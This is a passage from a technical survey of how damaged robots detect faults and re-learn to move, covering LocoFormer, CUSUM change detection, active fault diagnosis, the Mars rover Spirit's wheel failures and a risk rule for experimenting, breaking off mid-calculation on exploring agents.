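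Li and colleagues tested an estimator on a real robot. It infers each joint's remaining range of movement and the trunk's mass from 0.4 seconds of history. With it, a Go2 walked forward on flat ground with one leg fully locked or while carrying 5 kg, and policies without the estimator failed in both cases. The team locked the leg through the motor controller, without damaging it. The estimator is fast because it infers only joint range and trunk mass. It cannot report a bent shin, and could at best describe one as a change in those quantities.

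### Describing the damage in words

Some damage is hard to express as a number per joint but easy to describe in words, such as a punctured tyre with a broken spring behind it. *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (Pokhrel, Datar and colleagues, 2026) gives a wheeled vehicle's dynamics model a written description of the damage, which a language network turns into a list of numbers. Similarity in wording does not always match similarity in behaviour, since a "broken axle" and a "snapped half-shaft" have the same effect on the vehicle. The team therefore trained the system to match each description to ten seconds of driving with that damage. The dynamics model then predicts the next half-second of motion from the description, two seconds of recent driving and the planned commands.

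Their data came from a car simulator with six conditions, including a drop from a height of 5 to 15 metres and no damage. The model's error, averaged over these conditions, was 81% lower than that of ANYCAR, a rival model trained on healthy vehicles. When the vehicle had a broken axle, ANYCAR's error was still over six times the model's after ten minutes of extra training on data from the damaged vehicle. The method is attractive because it avoids those ten minutes, and driving a broken vehicle with a wrong model can break it further.

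The damage descriptions probably explain little of this gain. The new model also beat ANYCAR by 78% on undamaged vehicles, where there was no damage to describe. When Pokhrel and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong descriptions, the error hardly changed. For a broken axle, it was 0.28 with the right description and 0.29 with one that listed no damage. The difference was larger for vehicles dropped from a height, 0.31 against 0.39. Training on damaged vehicles and two seconds of recent driving seem to have given the model most of what it needed.

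The method also assumes that a separate health monitor provides the description. This was easy in the simulator, because the program keeps a record of every broken part. A technician who can see the vehicle could type in a sentence. A robot alone in a void would have to diagnose itself first, and by then it would have done much of the work the description was meant to save.

### LocoFormer

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) of Skild AI, an American company that makes control software for robots, used no list of faults. They generated about 100,000 simulated robots, some with two legs, some with four, and some with wheels on their feet. The robots varied in the arrangement of their joints, their masses, the strength of their controllers and their limits of movement, and none copied a robot on the market. One policy learned to control them all without receiving a description of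 any of them. It relies on in-context adaptation, which means changing behaviour based on recent experience held in memory while the network's weights stay fixed.

To teach this, Liu and colleagues grouped several trials on the same body into one episode and let the memory carry over from one trial to the next. Training maximises the expected value of

Σᵢ Σₜ γ^(t + Hᵢ₋₁) R(sₜ, aₜ)

where i numbers the trials, t the steps within a trial, R is now the reward for a single step, Hᵢ₋₁ is the number of steps in all earlier trials, and γ, slightly below one, makes later rewards count a little less. The sum covers every trial, so a movement that leads to a fall in the first can still pay off if it improves the second and third. For the large training runs, the team gave the policy a random amount of practice time, in which it could make as many attempts as would fit, followed by a final trial.

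The memory is a transformer that processes experience in segments of 128 steps. Each of its six layers also uses the stored results of the previous segment, so information can travel back one more segment with every layer. The memory can reach back at most 7 × 128 = 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at fifty steps a second. It has direct access only to the latest 255 steps, about five seconds, and older steps affect it only through later stored results.

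Liu and colleagues then tested the policy in simulation on ten real robot designs not used in its training, with 1,000 rough environments for each. The score is the distance covered towards a random goal, scaled from 0 to 1. LocoFormer averaged 0.96 without practice and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, while policies trained on each robot averaged 0.99. Practice helped most on TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, where it raised the score from 0.87 to 0.96. A policy that received the body's exact geometry but could remember only 64 steps scored 0.78 on average and 0.07 on TRON1. Another policy, trained the same way as LocoFormer but with an older kind of memory network, scored 0.37.

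None of the ten robots was broken, so these scores measure how well the policy transfers to new bodies. The evidence about damage comes from demonstrations on real robots:

| Change | What the robot did | Time to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Go2, one knee locked in software | Tipped forward, shifted its weight back, walked on three legs | 2–3 seconds |
| Go2, lower legs cut off | Stepped in place, then walked on its knees with large swings of the thighs | 7–8 seconds |
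| Go2-W, wheels locked in software while rolling | Changed to walking, and back to rolling once the wheels were free | Not given |
| Go2 on stilts | Took a few unsteady steps, then walked | Not given |
| Robot started upright on two legs without ankle motors | Fell in early attempts, then walked | Third attempt |

Liu and colleagues do not report how many attempts or failures there were in these cases. For the shortened legs, their text gives an adaptation time of 7–8 seconds, but a figure caption gives "tens of seconds". Some of the detail comes from the blog of Skild AI, which has a large interest in these results. Its post *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) repeats the times for the locked knee and the shortened legs, and adds that a robot run by a controller trained for that robot alone flipped over when its legs were cut. It also gives a range of "milliseconds to minutes"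 for adaptation, although none of the published cases took minutes. The Robot Report's *Skild AI raises $1.4B to build ‘omni-bodied’ robot brain* (2026) repeats the company's claim that its software copes with lost limbs and jammed wheels without retraining, and gives the company's valuation as more than $14 billion.

### Can variety replace re-learning?

A policy trained on enough different bodies can treat a damaged robot as another body. A Go2 without its lower legs is a short-legged robot with fewer joints, and the policy has practised on thousands of unusual robots. It only has to work out which kind of body it has now, which takes seconds. Its weights don't change, so a bad update can't ruin an old skill, and nearly all the falls happen in a simulator. The scores also leave very little room for retraining to improve on, at least for undamaged robots. The policy also worked on a body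 type outside its training, since the Go2 with the locked knee walked on three legs although the generator had produced no three-legged robots.

Other groups have found that one policy can control robots with different bodies. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained a single policy for robots with two, three and four legs. The policy also controlled simulated robots that were not in the training set, but it needs a file describing the robot's body, and that file would be out of date after an accident.

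The argument is strong for walking robots whose faults resemble something in the simulator, and this approach should probably be the default for them. The argument weakens as the change becomes less like those simulated. Liu and colleagues designed their generator by hand and name this as a limitation, because suitable practice tasks may be hard to design for other skills. The generator contains no tracked vehicles or arms, and training on varied bodies will not reveal that a passage is blocked.

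Skild AI's *Introducing S1* (August 2026) has the best figures on what retraining still adds, though they cover handling objects, not damage. A newer model watched one video of an unfamiliar task and then succeeded on 66% of the steps, while a similar model retrained on 2,000 demonstrations reached 86%. Skild AI expects the gap to shrink. In Wessling's *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* (2026), chief executive Deepak Pathak said that the broken-limb results came from an earlier model and that the company had not yet had time to extend S1 to humanoids.

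The length of the memory sets another limit. A robot walking on a bad knee keeps generating evidence about the knee, so an 18-second memory is plenty. If the robot stands still for a minute, its memory contains only standing, and it may have to rediscover the bad knee when it walks again. It also loses anything it learned about a slippery ramp five minutes ago, unless another part of the software saved it.

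Early falls are the most serious problem. In the simulator, a new trial begins as soon as the last one ends, and in the two-legged demonstration the team restarted the robot after each fall. A robot alone in rubble gets a second attempt only if the fall broke nothing and it can stand up again. A fall in training only reduces the reward somewhat, a very mild penalty if a real fall would end the mission. A 68 kg robot also hits the ground much harder than a 16 kg one. Engineers could raise the penalty, but that would probably make the policy less likely to try the movements it learns from.

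That willingness matters because LocoFormer still explores, although it avoids retraining. In its first seconds on a changed body, the robot steps in place or tips forward, and the policy gets information from the results about what its commands now do. Liu and colleagues do not show whether the policy chooses any of these movements to gain information, but its training rewards it for doing so whenever the information is useful later. The wheeled robot also went back to rolling when its wheels came free. It may have detected the change only because it was still standing on the wheels, and a freed wheel moves under load. A robot that limps to compensate for a loose connector gets no such evidence that the fault has cleared.

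### Sorting the expected faults

A team can sort its list of expected faults into three groups before the robot leaves the workshop, by asking these questions about each fault in turn:

1. Can the robot still do something useful, or at least get home, with this fault? If it cannot, the robot should stop in a safe position and call for help.
2. Can a simulator reproduce the fault, and can the team then impose it on the real robot to check? If so, train for it, starting with common faults and those that can topple the robot within a second.
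3. Can the robot's sensors reveal the fault, and can the robot try out actions without risking an irreversible state, such as a fall from which it cannot get up? If both are true, plan to detect the fault and re-learn, either by searching a stored set of gaits or by retraining on the robot.
4. If a fault passes none of these tests, the robot should stop.

Applied to some of the faults described so far, the questions give these answers:

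| Fault | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One weak or dead leg motor | Train for | Easy to simulate, and Kyon has walked with one |
| Locked knee | Train for | Can topple the robot at once, and a real Go2 has coped with it |
| Link bent in a collision | Detect and re-learn | Too many possible shapes to simulate them all |
| Familiar route blocked | Detect and re-learn | The body still works and only the map is wrong |
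| Flooded camera near a drop | Stop | The robot cannot see whether a trial is safe |

How to handle a failure depends on the robot and where it is working. A locked knee belongs under "train for" on a small warehouse robot. On a heavy robot walking along a ledge, it belongs under "stop", even if the policy has practised for it, because the robot could fall off in the two or three seconds that LocoFormer needed to adapt.

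## Detecting that something has changed

No team can simulate every bent link in advance, so the robot has to detect such damage in service before it can re-learn anything. A jammed track is obvious, but a slightly bent link may only make the robot slower and less steady, and may not match any known fault. The dynamics model helps because it describes how the robot moved before the damage, so its predictions become inaccurate once the robot moves differently.

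### Comparing predictions with the sensors

At every step, the software uses the dynamics model to predict the next n steps and stores the result. When those steps have passed, it compares the stored predictions with the sensor readings. For one sensor, the prediction residual at time t is

e(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ |x̂(t+i) − x(t+i)|, for i = 1 to n

where x̂ is the predicted reading and x the measured one. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, set n to 15 and average the result over all the robot's sensors. They compute a second residual for the reward, because the sensor residual alone does not show whether a change has hurt the robot's work.

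Predicting several steps ahead makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose a car on a wet floor brakes at 4 metres per second squared where the model predicts 5. After one step of 0.05 seconds, the predicted and measured speeds differ by 0.05 metres per second, which sensor noise can easily hide. After 15 steps, they differ by 0.75 metres per second.

At 20 steps a second, a 15-step comparison takes three-quarters of a second, which is too slow for a toppling robot. A network trained on particular faults is quicker. The one in *FT-WBC* (2026) needs no more than about 0.05 seconds to identify which of a robot's 12 leg motors has failed. Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni (2026), in *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments*, trained a detector for a single damaged limb, and its output selects a three-legged gait. Neither network was trained to recognise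 a bent body or a blocked route, so a robot also needs the slower residual alarm.

### A fixed threshold and a running sum

A healthy robot's residual also fluctuates, so the software needs a rule for what counts as abnormal. Domberg and Schildbach keep a rolling mean and standard deviation for each residual and treat any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean as a change. This rule judges each reading by itself, so a thousand readings in a row at two standard deviations above the usual mean would not trigger it.

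The CUSUM test (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds the evidence up. It keeps one number, S, which starts at zero and changes with each reading:

S ← max(0, S + z − k)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. The constant k is an allowance subtracted from S at every reading, and the max keeps S from falling below zero, so a long healthy period can't cancel later evidence of a fault.

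With k = 0.5 and h = 8, if the readings jump to z = 2, S rises from zero by 1.5 per reading and the alarm sounds at the sixth, when S reaches 9. If the readings rise only to z = 0.4, each one lowers S by 0.1 until it reaches zero, where it stays.

Real readings scatter around their mean, and scatter alone can sometimes push S over the limit. In a lecture on *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) gives an approximation for the average number of readings before an alarm:

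(e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / 2k², with b = h + 1.166

When a change raises the mean by δ standard deviations, k − δ replaces k. The table below compares the two tests, applying the three-standard-deviation limit only to upward jumps. It assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and that each reading is independent of the last.

| Rise in the mean (standard deviations) | Readings to alarm, fixed limit of 3 | Readings to alarm, CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 8) |
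|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 741 | 19,000 |
| 0.4 | 215 | 170 |
| 1 | 44 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |

CUSUM detects a moderate change much sooner than the fixed limit and gives about 26 times fewer false alarms. The fixed limit detects large jumps a reading or two sooner. Bourazas notes that engineers often run both.

At 50 readings a second, 741 readings take 15 seconds and 19,000 take a little over six minutes, so either test would interrupt a healthy robot far too often. Raising h fixes this with little added delay, because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with h while the delay grows only in proportion to it. In the tables of the statistics software company SAS, raising h from 4 to 6 with k = 0.5 increases the gap between false alarms from 335 readings to 2,553, and the time to detect a change of two standard deviations from 3.3 readings to 4.7.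 By the same approximation, h = 12 gives one false alarm in nearly six hours at 50 readings a second and detects that change in about nine readings.

False alarms become more frequent when successive readings are correlated. In Bourazas' example, a test designed to give one false alarm in 200 readings gives one in 38 when half of each reading's deviation carries over to the next. The problem is worse for residuals computed over 15 steps, because two successive residuals share 14 of their 15 measurements. To correct for this, Bourazas models the correlation on healthy data, subtracts it, and runs the test on what is left.

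### An alarm for an agent that is still learning

Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, used CUSUM on an agent that never stopped training. The agent was DreamerV3, a version of the Dreamer agent from the lava experiments, and it controlled a simulated two-legged walker. Yang applied CUSUM to the world model's training loss, which measures how far the model's predicted internal state is from the one it then infers from sensor data. A simpler signal, the model's one-step surprise at fresh data, was too weak and noisy to trigger detection reliably.

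A normal loss is hard to define because an agent's loss changes as it learns, even if its body and surroundings stay the same. The loss will eventually cross a threshold fixed at the start, even without a fault. Yang therefore measured z against the mean and standard deviation of the latest 100 readings, leaving out the most recent few. With one reading every 100 frames, this baseline covers about 10,000 frames and shifts as the agent learns.

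Yang then doubled gravity to simulate a heavy load. With k = 0.5 and h = 8, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames (two to ten readings) later in three runs. There were no false alarms before the shift, but this is limited evidence that they are rare. If the runs followed the schedule of the rest of the study, each had 40,000 frames before the shift, which gives about 1,000 readings across all three once the detector had warmed up. A much worse detector, with one false alarm per 1,000 readings, would still have had about a one-in-three chance of raising none. All three runs also started from the same trained agent. Yang's main subject is how the agent should recover after a change, and the detector controlled the response only in the gravity test.

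Because the baseline moves to allow for learning, the test can also miss gradual wear. Suppose a bearing dries out and the residual climbs by 0.005 standard deviations per reading. The baseline trails about 55 readings behind, so z settles near 0.27, which is below k, and S stays close to zero. After 2,000 readings the residual is ten standard deviations above where it started, and the alarm has probably not sounded. With a fixed baseline, the alarm would have sounded after about 160 readings. Yang leaves gradual drift to future work. A robot could run a second test against a baseline that a technician recorded at the last service, provided its model had stopped learning by then.

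### Three robots that re-learned after an alarm

In Domberg and Schildbach's system, also built on DreamerV3, an alarm restarts training while the robot goes on working. The world model learns only from data gathered after the change, and the policy then trains inside the updated model. The software ends training when the reward, the two residuals and three internal signals have settled. The internal signals are the world model's loss, the size of the improvements the policy is still finding, and the error in the estimates of long-term reward.

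The simplest test used a simulated two-dimensional walker like Yang's. At step 5,000 the software halved the gear ratio of a randomly chosen joint, and the walker kept losing its balance. The reward fell, the alarm sounded quickly, and within 10,000 steps, about two minutes of simulated time, most signals had nearly returned to their old values. Over ten runs the walker ended with slightly less reward than before because it still tripped now and then. The sensor residual varied widely between runs because the weak joint sometimes crippled the walker and sometimes made little difference.

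For the second test they simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot used for industrial inspection, after 25 million steps of training. At step 9,000 they cut the speed of all three motors in its right hind leg to a third. The robot tripped repeatedly and sometimes fell. On average it walked steadily again after 5,000 steps, or four minutes, though the slowest of the nine runs kept training until step 26,000. In one run, which they plot separately, the signals never settled and the software eventually ended the attempt. They do not say how often this happens. But the signals alone were enough to detect the failure, so the robot could at least have stopped and called for help.

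The third robot was a real one-tenth-scale model car that drove round a laboratory track, making 20 decisions a second. It earned reward for forward speed and lost it for hitting the walls. The first "fault" was the move from the simulator, where it had trained for 10 million steps, to the real track. The sensor residual surged at once, and the car drove jerkily, strayed close to the walls and crashed. After about 10,000 more steps, or eight minutes, its driving was stable. It took about 40,000 steps, over half an hour, to match the reward it had earned in simulation, as it learned to go faster and take corners more tightly.

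Then Domberg and Schildbach pulled socks over the rear wheels. The car slipped, sometimes spun in corners, and lost about 20% of its reward, but the sensor residual barely changed. In the individual sensor records, they found a clear peak in the prediction error for the car's rate of turn, which averaging over all the sensors had nearly hidden. Presumably the reward residual triggered the training this time. The car learned to drive slightly slower and no longer slipped.

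A robot without a trustworthy reward would have had only the sensor residual to go on, and could easily have missed the socks.

### How the alarm goes wrong

Averaging residuals across sensors can hide a fault in one of them. Suppose a robot has 20 sensors with independent noise, and a fault raises one sensor's residual by six standard deviations. The average rises by only 6/√20, or about 1.3, of its own standard deviations, well below a detection limit of three. Testing each sensor separately would catch the fault immediately, but 20 tests give 20 chances of a false alarm at every reading, so each limit has to rise to about 3.8 standard deviations to keep the overall false alarm rate the same.

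Testing each sensor separately has the opposite weakness. If a change raises all 20 residuals by 0.7 standard deviations, no single sensor stands out, but the average rises by 3.1 of its own standard deviations. In an earlier study, *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) found that global changes tended to produce small errors in many readings, while a local change, such as an altered elbow gear, produced a large error at the elbow and almost none elsewhere. Running both kinds of test takes little computation.

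The elbow test also shows that the normal residual depends on what the robot is doing. The healthy simulated arm's residual peaked at about 1.5 while it was picking up a ball, then dropped to about 0.4 as it held the ball still. The altered gear raised it to about 1.0. A fixed limit low enough to catch that fault would also have triggered a false alarm at every pick-up. *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (2024) compares a fixed limit with one that adapts during the drive, in a simulation of Mars's Jezero crater.

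Some correct alarms don't require re-learning. When Domberg and Schildbach hit a flying quadcopter with a broomstick, the residual spiked, then returned to its earlier level as soon as the quadcopter recovered its balance. Its dynamics had not changed. Checking whether the residual stays high before retraining can prevent unnecessary retraining after a knock.

Sensor faults are more dangerous because the robot may re-learn something false. The rover's simulated faults include a gyroscope that suddenly reads 10 degrees off and a dead front-left motor whose wheel drags along the ground. The dragging wheel should pull the rover to one side at every step, but the gyroscope fault causes only one jump in the reported heading. After that, a model that predicts each heading from the last reported one is right again, so the alarm stops and the rover drives 17 metres off course for every 100 it travels.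 If the software mistook the jump for a change in steering, it would corrupt a correct model. Comparing the gyroscope with a second source, such as the camera, would reveal the fault.

*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) describes a fault detector built on a world model and warns that new terrain may trigger it when nothing on a mobile robot is broken. It suggests periodically updating the reference for normal behaviour, or keeping separate references for the robot's body and its surroundings. In *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025), the ground vehicle's detector is meant to detect changes of terrain. After each reading, it updates the probability that the current situation has lasted one step, two steps and so on, and it reports a change when the most likely duration drops to zero. The result depends on how often the designer expects changes to occur.

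A robot can also adapt without a separate step to detect change. The world model in *ε-WM* (2026) continually corrects itself from its own prediction errors, with one fast and one slow adjustment, so it begins to adapt as soon as a prediction fails and needs no threshold. But it doesn't identify the cause of the error, which matters when the cause is a faulty sensor such as a gyroscope.

### Testing one explanation against another

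A residual can only reveal faults in the parts that the robot is using. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a fault dormant when the current policy produces exactly the same data with or without it. For example, a robot that walks on flat ground and hardly uses the motors that move its hips sideways can lose one of them and not detect the loss until it has to step over a pipe. *DARLING* (2026) addresses this by making the agent try neglected actions at set intervals, as the algorithms for choosing between gaits did, so that its change detector has data.

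Nguyen and Huynh's method sends a short test movement, or pulse, to one joint at a time. Beforehand, a model predicts how a healthy joint would respond and how a joint that has lost a known share of its strength would respond. The difference between these predictions is the fault's signature. The software subtracts the healthy prediction from the measured response and calculates how much of the remainder lies along the signature. It then updates the probability of a fault in each joint and picks the next pulse that should most reduce the expected harm relative to the pulse's cost.

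For example, suppose the software starts with a 50% chance that one of 12 joints has failed, split equally so that each joint has a probability of about 4%. It pulses the fifth joint, and the response is 20 times as likely if that joint is faulty as under any other explanation. The probability that the fifth joint has failed rises to 47%, and a second pulse with the same result raises it to 95%.

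In tests on six simulated bodies, the method found almost all dormant faults in the one-legged Hopper and 75% in HalfCheetah, where random pulses found 8.5%. It found only 16.5% in the humanoid, for which some rival methods did better. These rates come from trials in which a joint had failed, so they do not measure how often the method wrongly flags a healthy joint. The method also assumes that at most one joint has changed, and it misses mild faults because sensor noise hides the response to a pulse.

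Tests also help after an alarm that several faults could explain, as when either a weak thruster or a trailing net could have slowed the underwater vehicle. Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025) give a small example in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*. A machine has two controls, and in one version the second works at half strength. If the controller uses only the first, no amount of data will distinguish the two versions.

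The software keeps a model of each possible fault. Before every command, it calculates how far apart the models' predictions would be, relative to the noise, and chooses the command that separates them best. It scores each command by multiplying the separations of all pairs of models rather than adding them. With three models, a command with separations of 9, 9 and 0 has a higher average than one with 4, 4 and 4, but it leaves one pair of faults indistinguishable. Its product is zero, so the software chooses the second command.

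This was tested on a simulated Mars satellite that could lose turning force about any of three axes. Diagnosis using its ordinary steering commands failed over 45% of the time, even with a long record of data. When the commands were chosen to aid diagnosis, the failure rate fell rapidly as the record grew, and in the plotted run the satellite's movement hardly differed from normal. Halving the permitted strength of the commands made diagnosis worse, which is a problem for a damaged robot that can only risk small movements.

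The list of models will sometimes lack the true fault. Kong and colleagues' software therefore rejects any model that fits the data too poorly, and if it rejects them all, it starts again with equal probabilities instead of choosing the one that fits best. In a simulation of two leaking water tanks, a fifth of the trials had a fault that was not on the list. These two safeguards brought the active version's error rate to nearly zero, whereas without them the software got about a fifth of the trials wrong however much data it had.

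The same idea works for cameras. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) describes a space robot that turns itself to find out whether poor images come from a damaged sensor, a moving scene or bad visibility. When the robot turns, a scratch on the lens stays in the same place in the picture, while a rock shifts.

Software errors can also make a robot misbehave. *RoboDx* (2026) lists twelve explanations for a wheeled robot's misbehaviour, including a steering setting ten times too low, wheels 10% smaller than the software assumes, sluggish motors, noisy wheel sensors and no fault at all. Its full set of 27 tests can tell all twelve apart. If the steering setting is the cause, someone should correct the number, and the robot doesn't need to re-learn anything.

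## Deciding whether the robot may experiment, and keeping it safe

A diagnostic pulse takes time and moves a machine that may already be damaged. Before any test, the software must determine how long the robot can safely do nothing and how much harm a failed test could cause. The time available ranges from a fraction of a second for a drone to months for a Mars rover.

### How long a damaged robot can wait

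A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has the least time. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, describe one that weighs 1.15 kg. When it hovers, each rotor carries a quarter of the weight. If one rotor stops and the others hold their thrust, nothing balances the rotor diagonally opposite, and the drone starts to flip. Given its size and inertia, the tilt accelerates at roughly 50 radians per second squared. After 0.03 seconds the drone leans by little more than one degree. After 0.2 seconds it leans by nearly 60, and its thrust points more sideways than up. (The ordinary controller resists the tilt, so the real angles are smaller.)

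The team's software treats a motor as failed when its measured speed falls to 20% of the commanded speed. In one test, an experimenter jammed a propeller with a wooden stick while the drone hovered at a height of one metre. The software detected the failure within 27 milliseconds. The drone sank to 0.45 metres, then climbed back to its original height.

In simulation, Zhou and colleagues also tested a slower detector with the same kind of controller. When a motor died during a figure of eight, their own detector took 0.028 seconds and the drone recovered in all 20 flights. The slower detector took 0.225 seconds, and the drone recovered in 70% of flights. At take-off, with no height to spare, a delay of about 0.19 seconds ended in a crash. From a hover, the drone recovered every time with either detector. A lost propeller is harder to detect than a dead motor because the motor keeps turning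 at the right speed, so the software has to infer the missing thrust from the drone's motion. In the figure of eight, this took 0.184 seconds and the drone recovered in 90% of flights.

After detecting a failed rotor, the controller nearly stops the opposite one too, which keeps the drone level. The two remaining rotors turn in the same direction, so their drag spins the body the other way, and the controller stops trying to hold a heading. In *Autonomous Quadrotor Flight despite Rotor Failure with Onboard Vision Sensors*, Sun, Cioffi and colleagues (2021) flew a quadrotor that spun at over 20 radians per second, more than three turns a second. It hovered and moved between set points using only its own sensors, although the controller was given the failure information in advance. Zhou and colleagues slowed the spin to about 11 radians per second with small plates on the landing legs, and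 their drone then flew through a forest with a propeller missing. In *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure* (2026), a controller prepared beforehand kept a simulated 3 kg drone on its path after it lost a rotor in flight.

None of these drones explored. Engineers had worked out the fallback from the drone's physics, so in flight the software only had to identify the failed rotor and switch to the fallback.

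A legged robot that loses a leg mid-stride has about half a second before it topples. If it catches itself or sits down, it has hours. The table gives rough times for four kinds of robot. The figures for the legged and tracked robots are estimates that depend heavily on the site.

| Robot and fault | Time before inaction is fatal | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, rotor lost | About 0.2 seconds at take-off or in fast flight, longer in a hover | Tilt and height |
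| Legged robot, leg fails in mid-stride | About half a second, then hours if it gets down safely | Balance, then battery |
| Tracked robot in rubble, motor weak or route blocked | Minutes to hours | Battery, rising water, further collapse |
| Mars rover, wheel lost | Weeks to months | Winter sunlight on the solar panels |

### Spirit's dead wheel

NASA's rover Spirit landed on Mars in January 2004 for a mission of 90 Martian days. Five months later, its right front wheel began to draw too much current. Driving backwards spread the lubricant and fixed the problem for a time, according to *NASA's long-lived Mars rovers demand lots of care as they age*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the rover.

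The engineers also prepared for losing the wheel. SpaceNews' *As winter approaches on Mars, NASA's Opportunity rover* reports that they used a test rover on Earth to work out commands that corrected the steering when Spirit veered. *Spirit front wheel digs a trench* describes them lying on the laboratory floor and holding loose rocks in place to see whether the dead wheel would drag over them. They chose to drive in reverse, so that the wheel trailed behind the rover instead of digging in ahead of it. The wheel still dug a trench, and they then switched it back on to get the rover out.

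One of the Mars rover Spirit's wheel motors seemed to fail permanently on 13 March 2006, when the rover was about 120 metres short of the hill where it was to spend the winter. Engineers tested the wheel within three days, both on Spirit and on a testbed at JPL, according to Mars Daily's *Mars Rover Update Spirit Driving On Five Wheels*. The weakest sunlight was more than 100 days away, but Spirit already had only enough power to drive for about an hour a day. The team developed new ways of driving on five wheels at JPL and sent Spirit the commands. The new turns worked, but Spirit could not climb through the soft soil, so the team decided to back it downhill a few metres and take another route (SpaceRef, 2006). "We had to choose a closer ridge," the project manager, John Callas, says in Astronomy's *Will winter kill the Mars rovers?* By late April Spirit had reached a slope that faced the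 sun, where it would stay for about eight months (Rayl, 2006, *Mars Exploration Rovers Update*).

In spring 2009 Spirit's wheels broke through a crust into soft sand. After a few attempts to drive out, the team moved its experiments into a sandbox at JPL. The Planetary Society's *Spirit Stuck* describes a plan to try on Mars only what had worked reliably in the sandbox. Every failed attempt on Mars risked sinking the rover until its belly rested on rocks. The team could wait because wind had blown dust off the solar panels, which Callas said "buys us time" in NASA JPL's *Soft Ground Puts Spirit in Danger Despite Gain in Daily Energy*.

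In October the drivers rehearsed from outside the sandbox building, judging each move only from the data and pictures the test rover sent back, according to NASA JPL's *Team Runs Operational Test to Prepare for Extracting Spirit* (2009). In the first real attempt, on 17 November, the rover was set to stop if its tilt changed by more than a set limit of under one degree, and it stopped in less than a second. According to NASA JPL's *Tilt Parameters End First Extrication Drive* (2009), the team expected such stops and planned to relax the limits as its confidence grew. The aborted drive also gave the team a better measurement of the rover's tilt.

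Then the right rear wheel stalled as well. In December a test of electrical resistance suggested that the right front wheel, unused since 2006, might still move a little. Four days later it turned for about three and a half minutes and stopped again. NASA JPL's *Right-Front Wheel Rotations* (2009) calls this a surprise. For nearly four years the team had driven Spirit with a low estimate of what that wheel could do, much as a robot keeps avoiding a ramp that has dried. The trial also did some harm. The wheels turned enough to cover ten metres, but Spirit moved 2 millimetres forward and 4 millimetres down, partly because the revived wheel dug itself in.

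NASA JPL's *NASA's Mars Rover Spirit Starts a New Chapter* announced in January 2010 that NASA had given up trying to free Spirit and would use it as a stationary science station. Testing in the sandbox had spared the rover many bad trials, but it had taken about six months, and Scientific American's *Spirit rover's first dash for freedom is a short one* notes that it never produced a foolproof plan. NASA said the last drives had gone best, but they had to end because winter was coming. Starting earlier might have freed the rover, or might have buried it sooner. Experimenting on a copy is much safer than experimenting on the robot, but it still uses up the robot's limited time.

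### Fallback, retreat, help or experiment

Spirit's team used all the responses open to a damaged robot. It used a prepared fallback (driving in reverse), retreated to a closer ridge, brought in people and equipment the rover didn't have, and experimented.

If the robot has half a second to respond, only a prepared fallback is fast enough. Once the fallback has made the robot stable, the software should call for help, because a radio message uses almost no resources and doesn't commit the robot to a course of action. Retreat is a good next choice if the robot can return over known ground using movements that still work, because it requires little new knowledge. However, a weakened track may not be able to climb a slope that the robot came down easily.

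Whether to experiment while waiting depends on the odds. Let q be the chance that the robot survives if it doesn't experiment, and q′ the chance that it survives once experiments have taught it to move again. If the experiments themselves destroy the robot with probability d, they are worth making when (1 − d)q′ > q, or

d < 1 − q/q′

If a crew digging towards the robot has a 0.95 probability of reaching it, experiments are worth making only if their total risk of destroying the robot is below 5%, even if they would guarantee an escape (q′ = 1). Now suppose water is rising, and the robot has a 20% chance of surviving if it sits still. If a new gait would raise that to 60%, the robot should accept a risk of up to 67% to learn it. If learning the gait takes 50 trials with equal risks, each trial may carry a risk of up to about 0.1% in the first situation and 2.2% in the second.

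An experiment is useless if the robot would do the same thing whatever it found out. In that case q′ equals q, so by the formula no risk is acceptable.

The estimates of q will often be poor, and the sum covers only what happens to the robot. A robot that is almost certainly lost risks very little by leaning on a loose block, but doing so could seriously harm a survivor lying under it. Danger to people therefore needs a separate limit that applies however bad the robot's prospects are.

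### Agents that explore for ever

A robot can weigh the risk of each trial during a single emergency, but these risks accumulate over a long life. Theorists have shown that an agent can make a mistake either by stopping exploration or by continuing it.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an ideal agent for a world about which it knows nothing. It gives some initial probability to every world that a computer could simulate, revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run it. Hutter conjectured that, averaged over time, AIXI would eventually do as well as possible in any of these worlds. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it would not, because AIXI eventually stops exploring (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011, *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*).

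Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show how this happens with a small example. One action always pays 0.5. Another pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 at every step from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never pays at all. The agent discounts later rewards by 0.9 a step. At the very start, there is a 25% chance that the second action already pays. Trying it once, and going back to the safe action if it fails, is worth

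0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

which beats the 0.5 from never trying. But suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing. The chance that it will ever pay is now only 1 in 103. One more trial is worth at most

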